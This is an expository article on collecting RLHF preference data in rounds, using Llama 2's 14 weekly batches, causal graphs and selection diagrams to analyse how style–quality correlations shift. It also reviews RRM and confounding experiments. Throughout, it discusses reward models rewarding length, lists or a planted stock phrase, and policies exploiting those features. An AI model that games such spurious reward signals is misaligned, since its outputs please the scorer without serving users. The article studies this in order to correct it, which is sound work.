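# Collecting preference data from successive policies in RLHF, and how the causes behind the labels shift between rounds

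## How are preferences collected in rounds, and why did Llama 2 do it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators read two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to express as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary.

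Annotators judge only the responses they read. Training changes how the language model writes, so their choices become a poorer guide to its later responses. Some developers therefore ask annotators to compare responses from the newest model, train again, and repeat the cycle several times. It is then unclear how much of what developers learned from earlier comparisons still holds. Suppose longer answers were also better in the first set of comparisons. By the fourth set, the model may write at length whether or not the extra text is useful, so length may no longer indicate a better answer.

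Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, is a well-documented example of collecting preferences in rounds. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) explains how the team gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and gives statistics for each batch.

### From a comparison to a new policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ to every possible response $a$ to a prompt $x$. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses $a^1$ and $a^2$, and a label that records which response the annotator preferred.

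The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. No annotator ever supplies the right number, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, write as

$$P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x, a^1, a^2) = \sigma\big(R(x,a^1) - R(x,a^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

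Here $R$ is the true reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. Only the difference in reward matters. Two responses with equal rewards split the annotators evenly; a lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. To fit a reward model $r$, the developer minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_c) - r(x,a_r)\big)$$

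averaged over the dataset, where $a_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $a_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point, so training works hardest on the comparisons that the scores get wrong.

This loss does not account for the annotator's reasons. If the chosen response is usually the longer one, a reward model that adds points for length achieves a lower loss, whether annotators liked the length itself or liked better content that happened to be longer. The two cases can look identical within one dataset.

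The Bradley–Terry assumption is also strong. It requires preferences to be transitive, so if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that human choices break this rule, especially when a dataset pools different groups' choices. They also note that Bradley–Terry reward models tend to predict only around 70% of labels correctly.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

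$$r(x,a) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for including this term. It preserves some variety in the responses, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

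A round is one cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and updating the policy. Comparisons are on-policy if their responses come from the current policy rather than an older version or another model.

### A causal graph of one comparison

Ye and colleagues describe the collection of a comparison as a sequence of draws. A prompt comes from some distribution $d_0$, each response comes from a policy given that prompt, and the label comes from a probability that depends on the prompt and both responses. Multiplied together, the steps give

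$$p(x, a^1, a^2, y) = d_0(x)\; \pi^1(a^1 \mid x)\; \pi^2(a^2 \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, a^1, a^2),$$

where $y$ is the label. They use this as a statistical model. Read as an account of what produces what, it is also a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which:

```
policy 1                 →  response 1
policy 2                 →  response 2
prompt                   →  response 1, response 2, label
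response 1, response 2   →  label
```

The strongest assumptions in such a diagram are the arrows it leaves out. This one has no arrow from either policy to the label, so it assumes that the model's identity affects the annotator's choice only through the text. That is plausible if the interface hides the model's name, though annotators may have clues other than the text. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) mentions that annotators complained that some models responded more slowly than others, and that the team raised their pay to compensate. The paper reports no effect on the choices, but a difference in speed is one way a policy might influence an annotator other than through the text.

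The last factor in the product, $P(y \mid x, a^1, a^2)$, is the labelling rule. It gives the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other, given the prompt and both responses. Bradley–Terry is one possible form for it. The rule is specific to a particular group of annotators and their instructions, and it covers every possible pair of responses, including pairs that no policy has generated yet.

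An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its usual causes, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Deploying a new policy is an intervention on the top two lines of the diagram. A researcher who turns a response's paragraphs into a bulleted list without changing the content is intervening on the response itself. This second kind of experiment measures a style effect, which is how much the label changes when only the form of a response changes. Style means length, lists, emoji and tone, and quality means how well the content serves the request. The simple graph combines both in a single box for each response.

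### How Meta collected its comparisons

Meta's team began with supervised training, for which annotators wrote both prompts and answers. The team stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. When it closely read 180 of them, it found that the model's own outputs were often competitive with what the annotators had written, and it moved its annotation budget to comparisons.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and two variants of the model each produced a response, at varied temperatures (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). The annotator had to choose one response, then grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Touvron and colleagues used two variants and varied the temperature to increase diversity. The pairing also affects how differences in style relate to differences in quality within a pair,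 which a later section derives. Dialogues averaged about four turns, so the "prompt" often included earlier exchanges with a model.

Meta's team collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. One of its entrance tests for annotators had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's own preferences on more than 26 of them. The Llama 2 preference labels therefore come from people selected partly because they agreed with the team.

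The team used the grades to set a margin $m$ in the loss, replacing the difference in scores with $r(x,a_c) - r(x,a_r) - m$. Clearer preferences got a larger $m$; in one version it was 3 for "significantly better" and fell by one with each grade to 0. In clear cases, the reward model then had to score the two responses further apart to reach the same loss. This raised average accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%. With the margin, a gap in scores no longer converts directly into a probability of preference the way it does under plain Bradley–Terry.

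Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches and set aside 1,000 from each as a test set. It trained the final helpfulness reward model on all of its remaining helpfulness data, plus a share of safety data and public datasets. Meta produced five policies over the 14 batches, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, so what it calls a batch is less than a full round. The published batch statistics do not list which policies generated the responses in each batch.

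Up to V4, the team updated the policy only by best-of-K selection, or rejection sampling. For each prompt, the current policy wrote K responses, the best reward model then available scored them, and the team trained the policy to reproduce the highest-scoring one. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these samples, and the team trained the smaller models on its selected responses. After V4, the team added a second stage with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO takes one response per prompt, adjusts the policy slightly according to the score, and draws the next response from the adjusted policy. Best-of-K selection draws all its samples from a fixed policy, but Touvron and colleagues note that repeating it over several versions narrows the difference.

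### The case for fresh comparisons

Meta says it collected preferences in step with the policy to keep the reward model accurate. Llama 2-Chat's responses changed as it improved, and Touvron and colleagues warn that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". They therefore gathered comparisons of responses from the latest versions before each new round of tuning. They cite earlier work for this degradation, but do not report testing a reward model from an early batch on a late one, which would show it in their own system. The 1,000 comparisons they held out from every batch would have allowed this test.

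There is still good reason to expect a problem, because a policy can change a lot during training. Ye and colleagues infer from the training curves of Bai and colleagues that the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeds $e^{25}$, or roughly 72 billion. Small changes per token can produce a ratio this large. In a response of 250 tokens (words or fragments of words), each token's probability only has to rise by about a tenth. Even so, the earlier policy would almost never have written the later policy's typical responses, so the reward model has to score them by extrapolation.

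Bai and colleagues had gone further the year before and tried to measure the benefit of collecting preferences in rounds. They were concerned that reward models were unreliable at high scores. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores were similar at first, but later the model not used for optimisation gave the policy lower scores. They attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring data, and proposed having annotators compare responses from the best available policy, adding these comparisons to the existing data, retraining, and repeating the process.

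Their helpfulness data came in three portions: 44,000 comparisons from an initial model, 52,000 from best-of-K selection, mostly with K at 16, and 22,000 from a series of RLHF policies, which the team updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, they trained two policies under identical settings, one on the 44,000 initial comparisons and the other on about 15,000 from each portion. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on all three portions.

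This is the best evidence in the early work that newer comparisons are more useful than older ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from weekly updating, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-K selection on a single fixed policy. Bai and colleagues add that their annotators probably improved during the project, in which case the later comparisons had better labels as well as better responses.

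### What changed from batch to batch

The statistics that Touvron and colleagues print cover helpfulness and safety together. A selection of batches shows the drift:

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
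| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

Batches grew because Meta hired more annotators and the annotators got faster with practice. As a result, the last four weeks supplied 55% of all comparisons and the first five weeks supplied under 10%. A reward model trained on the pooled data learns mostly from the late policies, even if every early comparison is kept.

Examples nearly doubled in length. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate effort to collect more dialogues with several turns. That fits the second half of the run, when the average rose from 3.6 turns to 4.3, but not the run as a whole, since the first batch averaged 4.4. Single responses grew by a little over 60% from the first batch to the last, with a dip around the fifth, so this feature of style changed a great deal within 14 weeks.

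The prompts also changed, as Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple requests and work up to harder ones. When the team scored responses to each batch's prompts, the scores fell over successive batches, which it took as a sign that the later prompts were harder. A difference between an early and a late batch may therefore reflect the new policy, the new prompts or both, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

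The share of comparisons labeled "negligibly better or unsure" also rose steeply over time, while the share labeled "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues show this in a chart but don't give percentages in the text. They attribute the change to better policies producing pairs of equally good responses, which annotators find hard to choose between. That seems likely, although harder prompts could also contribute if they left annotators less sure which answer was right.

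Near-ties matter because reward models predict them poorly. On Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when the annotator had rated the chosen response "significantly better". Agreement fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better", and 54.7% for near-ties, not much above the 50% expected from guessing. The average was 63.2%.

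Average accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next even if the reward model stays equally accurate at each grade. If a batch had equal shares of the four grades, these figures would give an average of 66%. If the shares shifted to 10, 20, 30 and 40%, with near-ties the most common, the average would drop to just under 62%. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that the reward model had gone stale. Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline. Their final reward model, trained on all three portions of the data, reached 74% accuracy on held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% on those from best-of-K selection and 67% on those from the weekly policies. Because the model had trained on every kind of data, lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, and they attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. Their figures exclude the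 weakest preferences, whereas Meta gave near-ties their own grade and a margin of zero.

Meta's published accuracies pool the test sets of all the batches, so they cannot show whether accuracy within a grade held steady over time. For anyone interested in style, a larger gap is the lack of a style–quality correlation for any batch, in either the main text's account of RLHF or the appendices on fine-tuning and annotation. This is the correlation, across pairs, between the difference in style and the difference in quality. Average response length shows that responses got longer, but it combines chosen and rejected responses. It therefore cannot show whether the longer response in a pair was chosen more often in the first week than in the fourteenth, or whether it was the better response.

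### How the third version lost its rhymes

One failure involved which responses the team trained the policy on. For the first three versions, best-of-K selection drew only on samples from the version immediately before, so V3 trained only on samples from V2. The policy kept improving overall, but Touvron and colleagues noticed that V3 had more trouble than earlier versions writing poems with rhyming lines. They found this by reading outputs and give no measurement.

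From then on, they added the highest-scoring samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training set. They report that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but again they give no figures. They compare the loss of ability to forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns something new, and leave the exact cause for further research.

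The final reward model trained on comparisons from every batch, while V3 trained only on the output of V2. If V2 used a skill poorly or rarely, good examples of it would have been scarce among the samples available to V3, however well the reward model could recognise them, because best-of-K selection can only choose among responses that some policy has written. Adding samples from earlier versions widened the choice, but it also meant that later versions trained partly on off-policy text, even though the project had spent money to keep its comparisons on-policy.

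### Before and after Llama 2

The idea of collecting preferences in batches came from an experiment with continuous collection. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gathered labels, trained the reward model and updated the policy at the same time. This gave the best results on summarisation, but the system was hard to debug and the quality of the labels was hard to control. The finished model mostly copied sentences from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues later recounted that the annotators liked copied sentences and often disagreed with the researchers about what made a good summary. The 2019 paper concluded that batches were "the right middle ground" between continuous collection and a single fixed dataset.

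Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed that advice. They sent large batches of summaries to annotators, retrained the reward model on all the labels collected, and trained new policies against it. Slower collection left time for instructions, questions and feedback, and the annotators came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The researchers write that they had no systematic plan for choosing policies and sampled from whichever seemed best at the time. Their first reward model trained on 10,790 comparisons, which involved only summaries from humans and an early supervised model. By the fourth reward model, the total was close to 65,000, but fewer than a quarter of those comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Collecting in rounds therefore does not by itself make a dataset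 on-policy. Bai and colleagues then shortened the interval between rounds to about a week, and Meta kept to that pace for longer and on a far larger scale.

Collecting new preferences in every round is expensive. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, argue that it also complicates the whole system and requires constant work on the quality of the labels. They tried to keep the reward model up to date without new human labels. In the more successful of their two methods, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt and an algorithm groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, a response from it is labelled as preferred to a response from outside it. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to a reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO, a small advantage for a benchmark of 805 instructions. The responses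 in these comparisons are on-policy, but the labels reflect which answer the policy gives most often, and people may prefer a different one.

Others have a language model choose between responses, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An AI judge can label the responses of every new policy within hours, so collecting in rounds becomes quick and cheap. The arrows in the causal graph stay the same, but the labelling rule changes and includes any stylistic biases the judge has. Human comparisons were still in use in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main difficulties in its chapter on preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on responses from the model being trained. Meta used repeated rounds again in a later project, CharacterFlywheel, whose results belong with the measurements across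 rounds.

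## What changes in the causal graph when the policy is replaced?

The causal graph of a single comparison starts with a policy and ends with a label. When developers collect preferences in rounds, the label also influences the next policy, and so the responses that annotators compare next. Over two rounds the graph is:

```
prompts 1, policy 1                 →  responses 1
prompts 1, responses 1, annotators  →  labels 1
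prompts 1, responses 1, labels 1    →  reward model 1
policy 1, reward model 1            →  policy 2
prompts 2, policy 2                 →  responses 2
prompts 2, responses 2, annotators  →  labels 2
```

"Annotators" covers the people, their tastes and their instructions. Every arrow runs forward in time, so the graph has no loops, but a long path leads from the labels of round 1 to the labels of round 2. For example, suppose annotators slightly prefer lists in round 1. Reward model 1 then scores lists higher, so policy 2 writes lists in nearly every response. In round 2 the annotators mostly compare one list with another, so their labels provide little evidence of whether they prefer lists.

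The two batches are therefore not independent samples of one process. But policy 2 influences the new labels only through the text it writes. If the annotators keep the same tastes and instructions, anyone who knew their labelling rule could predict how they would split on a round 2 pair without knowing how policy 2 was produced. This is the main reason to hope that developers can reuse what they learned in round 1.

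*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) describes a similar sequence in medicine. In a long drug trial, researchers find that a marker such as cholesterol predicts heart disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, which changes cholesterol levels in the population, and researchers have to estimate the original drug's effect again. Reward models can create the same problem, because once a reward model rewards a feature that used to accompany good answers, training produces that feature directly.

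### Replacing one way of writing with another

Deploying a new policy changes the random procedure that generates responses, but doesn't fix the response at any particular text. Researchers call this a soft intervention, and *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) defines it as the replacement of a mechanism, with the textbook intervention as a special case. The textbook intervention fixes a variable at one value, as when a trial gives every patient the drug.

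If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, the distribution of comparisons in round $t$ is

$$p_t(x, a^1, a^2, y) = d_t(x)\; \pi_t(a^1 \mid x)\; \pi_t(a^2 \mid x)\; P(y \mid x, a^1, a^2).$$

A new policy replaces the two middle factors. The last factor has no subscript $t$, which expresses the assumption that annotators judge as before.

Style and quality are both features of the finished text, so any correlation between them across responses comes from $\pi_t$ and the prompts. Suppose a policy writes a list when a question has several well-supported answers and a paragraph otherwise. Its lists may be better than its paragraphs on average, even though the list format doesn't improve the answers. If the next policy writes lists for everything, a list no longer indicates a better answer.

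*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that few answers are both complete and concise, because a complete answer often needs elaboration. A better policy may write more such answers, but no policy can fit a long proof into ten words. A developer can therefore expect links like this one to weaken more slowly from one policy to the next than the link between lists and quality.

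### What "the structure shifted" can mean

When length predicts the label in one round but not in the next, a developer may say that the causal structure has shifted. That could describe several different events, and the right response depends on which one occurred.

The simplest change is an input shift. The new policy writes different responses, or annotators bring different prompts, but the same share of annotators would still prefer each response in any given pair. Averages over the dataset can change a lot, including the reward model's accuracy and the share of comparisons that the longer response wins. Even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed, the round 1 labels cover only the kinds of pairs that policy 1 produced, so the reward model has to extrapolate to other pairs.

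Alternatively, the labelling rule may have changed. New instructions, new annotators or growing irritation with a stock phrase could change how votes split on the same pair. If so, old comparisons misrepresent current preferences even on the pairs they cover, and collecting more data under the old rule would not help. Whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

An arrow can also seem to appear or vanish because of how the analyst chose or measured the variables. Suppose policy 1 never uses emoji. The responses compared in round 1 then never differ in emoji use, so a graph fitted to that round has no arrow from emoji to the label. The arrow appears when policy 2 starts using emoji, although annotators might have reacted the same way in round 1 if they had seen any.

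Merging two variables can reverse an effect. Suppose 100 extra words of useful detail raise a response's chance of winning by 6 points, while 100 words of padding lower it by 4. If 80% of the extra words in round 1 are detail, 100 extra words raise the chance by 4 points ($0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 4$). If only 20% are detail in round 2, 100 extra words lower it by 2 points. An analyst who records only length would conclude that annotators had started to dislike long answers, even though their reactions to detail and padding had not changed.

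Omitted variables can cause a subtler problem, in which the labelling rule itself seems to move. Suppose that each user judges the responses to their own prompts, and let $u$ stand for the user's taste, which the dataset doesn't record. Then

$$P(y \mid x, a^1, a^2) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, a^1, a^2, u)\, P(u \mid x, a^1, a^2).$$

The first factor describes how people with a given taste choose. The second describes who tends to see this pair, which a policy can change. For example, half the users might like brevity and choose a short response over a long one 80% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time. If the policy's responses don't depend on the user's taste, users choose the short response in 55% of these comparisons. The next policy might have access to saved preferences and write short responses mainly for people who like them. If those people make up 90% of the users who see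 such a pair, the short response is chosen 75% of the time, even though nobody's taste has changed.

Whether a new policy can change the apparent rule depends on the arrows into the responses. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, draw different graphs for two public datasets. In HH-RLHF, which came from the project of Bai and colleagues, annotators worked on either helpfulness or harmlessness, and in the graph this task influences the models' responses only through the prompt. In SHP, which consists of Reddit posts and replies, the norms of each community directly influence both the replies and the votes, so Le and colleagues add an arrow from the community to the responses. In a graph like the one for HH-RLHF, $P(u \mid x, a^1, a^2)$ reduces to $P(u \mid x)$, which a new policy does not change. With the extra arrow, a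 change in who or what writes the responses can alter the apparent rule. Giving a policy a memory of its users could therefore make a graph like the one for HH-RLHF more like the one for SHP.

### Selection diagrams

In 2011 Pearl and Bareinboim introduced a notation for such differences, called selection diagrams, in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*. An analyst starts with a causal graph that two populations share. For every variable whose mechanism (including any random noise in it) might differ between them, the analyst adds a selection variable with an arrow into it. If nothing except the policy has changed between rounds, the diagram is:

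```
selection variable (new policy)  →  responses
prompts                          →  responses, labels
responses                        →  labels
```

Having no selection arrow into the labels means that annotators judge as before. If they also bring harder prompts, the prompts need their own selection arrow. If an analyst adds a selection arrow to every variable, anything learned in one population might not hold in the other, so the analyst has to estimate everything again.

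Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect transportable if its value in a new population can be computed from experiments and observations in the old population and observations in the new one. The computed value must be the same under every model that fits the diagram. Their basic example is a trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution.

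The same approach indicates what a developer can carry over between rounds:

| What changed | What carries over from round 1 | What needs new data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or prompts | The labelling rule; the style effect within each kind of pair | The style–quality correlation, the style coefficient and the average style effect |
| Labelling rule | How a given policy writes, including its style–quality correlation | Style effects and everything else that involves the labels |
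| Contents of a merged variable | The effects of its separate parts | The effect of the merged variable |

The entry for style effects depends on the analyst having sorted the pairs by everything that alters the effect. No such sorting is needed when a selection arrow points only into the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that such an arrow does not change the treatment's effect, because randomisation in the original experiment removes the influence of how people normally come to receive the treatment. If policy 2 simply used lists more often, and the pairs were otherwise like those of round 1, the average effect of adding a list would carry over unadjusted, but a real update usually changes quality too.

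These results require a correct diagram, which can't always be inferred from the data. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two diagrams can fit exactly the same observations but require different formulas. The developer therefore has to know, or find out by experiment, which mechanism changed.

The standard theory also has trouble when an arrow is present in one population's graph but not the other's. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains that the theory assumes both populations have the same variables and the same graph, and that the analyst knows which mechanisms differ. In a footnote, Pearl and Bareinboim relax this somewhat by letting the analyst start from the new population's graph, but they leave aside cases where an arrow reverses or where the old graph has arrows that the new one lacks. For emoji, detail and padding, the better remedy is to include the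 missing variable in both rounds' graphs, even if it never varied in one of them.

### How a rise in near-ties raises the average style effect

Suppose that in round 1 a researcher adds lists to randomly chosen responses without changing their content. A list raises a response's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in near-ties, where the two responses are about equally good, and by 2 points in all other pairs. Near-ties make up 30% of the pairs.

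Let $\Delta(z)$ be the effect in pairs of type $z$, and $P^*(z)$ the share of such pairs in the new round. If the effect within each type stays the same, the new average effect is

$$\Delta^* = \sum_z \Delta(z)\, P^*(z).$$

In round 1, the average effect of lists is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4$ points. If near-ties make up 70% of the pairs in a later round, it is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$ points. The average has risen by almost three-quarters, although no annotator's preferences have changed. The share of near-ties grew in Llama 2's preference data, so the example is relevant to real data, but Meta published no style effects to put into the formula.

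The Bradley–Terry model makes a gap of this kind likely. Suppose a list always adds 0.4 to the reward. Between otherwise equal responses, it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the response with the list would already lead by 2.7 points of reward without it, the list raises its chance only from 94% to 96%. The effect on reward is a single number that carries over without reweighting, while the effect on votes depends on how evenly matched the responses are. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their conditions describe a worst case, where any variable might alter any effect, and that more results carry over if the analyst can assume that effects add up. The Bradley–Terry model supplies such an assumption, though it may be wrong.

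The formula needs a measure of near-ties that style doesn't influence. Meta's grade of "negligibly better or unsure" wouldn't work, because annotators gave it after seeing the formatting, and a list might have led them to grade a near-tie as "slightly better". Pearl and Bareinboim warn against this simple weighting when the treatment affects the variable used for grouping. Separate graders who compare the content of the two responses in plain text might provide a better measure.

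A convenient substitute, such as a small gap between the reward model's scores, carries a different risk. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded language skill instead of age, although only age alters the treatment's effect. If skill relates to age differently in the two cities, New Yorkers with a given level of skill differ in age from people in Los Angeles with the same level, so the effects measured at each level in Los Angeles don't apply in New York. Reward-model scores are likely to have this problem. In round 1, similar scores may usually mean similar quality. After training has pushed the scores up, two responses may score alike because both have the style that the reward model rewards, even though one has much better content.

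### RRM and responses to other prompts

Researchers have also published causal graphs of the label itself, without following them over rounds. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model), divide what annotators see into two parts. A contextual signal $S$ is how well the responses serve the prompt, and it depends on the prompt and both responses. An artifact $A$ depends on the responses alone, and includes length, bold type and stock openings. The graph is:

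```
prompt, response 1, response 2  →  signal S
response 1, response 2          →  artifact A
signal S, and perhaps A         →  label
```

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary comparisons can't always show whether the arrow from $A$ to the label exists. In their extreme case, the signal $S$ and the artifact $A$ are perfectly correlated. A rule that rewards only the signal then predicts the same labels as one that also rewards the artifact, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two rules.

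Liu and colleagues address this by adding comparisons that use responses written for other prompts. For each prompt, they take its two responses and four more from two other examples, which makes 15 possible pairs. One is the original comparison. Eight pair an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and the on-topic response is labeled the winner. The other six pair two off-topic responses and are labeled ties. If chosen responses often contain bold type, bold type now also appears in off-topic responses that lose or tie, so it predicts the label less well. Liu and colleagues kept the added comparisons that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong, which expanded the dataset from about 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

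RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Each reward model was then used to pick the best and worst of five responses to a prompt, and a policy was trained on those pairs. Under an automated judge, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% for the baseline policy and 52.5% for the policy trained with RRM. The RRM policy's responses were also shorter, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416.

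Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. Because they added the phrase themselves, they knew it had nothing to do with quality. They then added it at random to new responses and had each reward model select the best. The ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

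Their further claim, that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from artifact to label, is too strong as a statement about people. If annotators choose responses because they contain lists, constructed comparisons can change what the reward model learns, but not why the annotators made their original choices. The original comparisons stay in the dataset, and in about 60% of them the chosen response is the longer one. The added comparisons make that pattern less useful for the reward model to learn, but don't erase it.

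RRM's causal graph should still hold when the policy is replaced, because signal and artifact are properties of the text, regardless of which policy wrote it. But how strongly they correlate depends on the policy, so it may be impossible to tell from one policy's comparisons whether artifacts affect the label, yet possible from the next policy's. A new policy is more likely to cause problems for the data augmentation, which can balance only the artifacts that appear in the collected responses. If policy 2 begins to use emoji, a reward model trained with RRM on round 1 has had no chance to learn that emoji are irrelevant. The developer can repeat the augmentation on new responses, and the comparisons it adds need no annotators.

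Some styles also follow the topic. If a policy uses code blocks only for programming questions, then in a mixed pair for a programming prompt, the on-topic response has the code block and wins. The augmentation could teach the reward model to value the usual format for each kind of question. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the method also assumes that features independent of the prompt are spurious. If people value politeness in every answer, politeness counts as an artifact in RRM's graph. Liu and colleagues tested policies after one stage of training and collected no further human comparisons, so their results don't show how the method performs over several rounds.

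### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model the prompt and both responses as a treatment given to the annotator, and the label as its outcome. In their graph, the prompt and each response determine a hidden reward, and the two rewards determine the label. The policy affects the probability that a given annotator receives a given pair, much as a doctor's habits determine who gets a drug. Replacing the policy therefore changes how treatments are assigned, and in Pearl and Bareinboim's theory that change alone does not alter treatment effects.

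Observed choices reveal these effects only if two conditions hold. Nothing unrecorded may influence both the text people see and how they judge it, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing. Language has far too many combinations for any dataset to cover, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the second condition. They require only that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing, provided that those features capture everything in the text that affects the reward.

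The condition on unrecorded influences can fail when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more technical questions than other users, receive answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more. To study the effects of this failure, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, where annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An earlier team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as helpfulness judgements on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

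They created six training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied $\rho$, the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's objective. At $\rho = 0.5$ the two are unrelated; at $\rho = 1$ they always match, as in the original data. (With equal numbers of both objectives and the same $\rho$ for each, the ordinary correlation is $2\rho - 1$.) They trained three reward models, all of which received the objective as an input. The standard model read it alongside the text. Another first built a shared representation of the text and then had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from the shared representation, and the reward model trained to make this guess fail. Accuracy on comparisons where prompt and objective did not match was:

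| $\rho$ in training | Standard | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Meanwhile, the standard model's accuracy on matching comparisons rose from 60.9% to 64.1%. A developer who tested only on held-out data from the original collection would have seen the reward model improve while it got worse on mismatched comparisons. When the training data still contained some mismatched examples, the adversarial model outperformed the standard model, by 4.6 points at $\rho = 0.8$. At $\rho = 1$ it did slightly worse, since no design can recover combinations that never occur in the training data. The absolute accuracies are low, perhaps partly because the team trained only small networks on top of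 a frozen language model. The labels for mismatched comparisons also did not come from people.

The experiment changed how prompts were matched with objectives but drew responses from the same pool, so it doesn't imitate a new policy. Another of their experiments comes closer. They took responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled each pair by a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three-quarters. They then varied the correlation, across training pairs, between the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following. As that correlation rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

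The formula that produced the labels never changed, so this is a pure input shift. Opposing pairs are harder in any case, because the two differences partly cancel out, which probably explains why accuracy on them was lower even at zero correlation. The further decline has a simple statistical cause. When one response is better on both features, it wins whatever the weights, and the comparison reveals nothing about their relative importance. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the share of pairs in which the features disagree is

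$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

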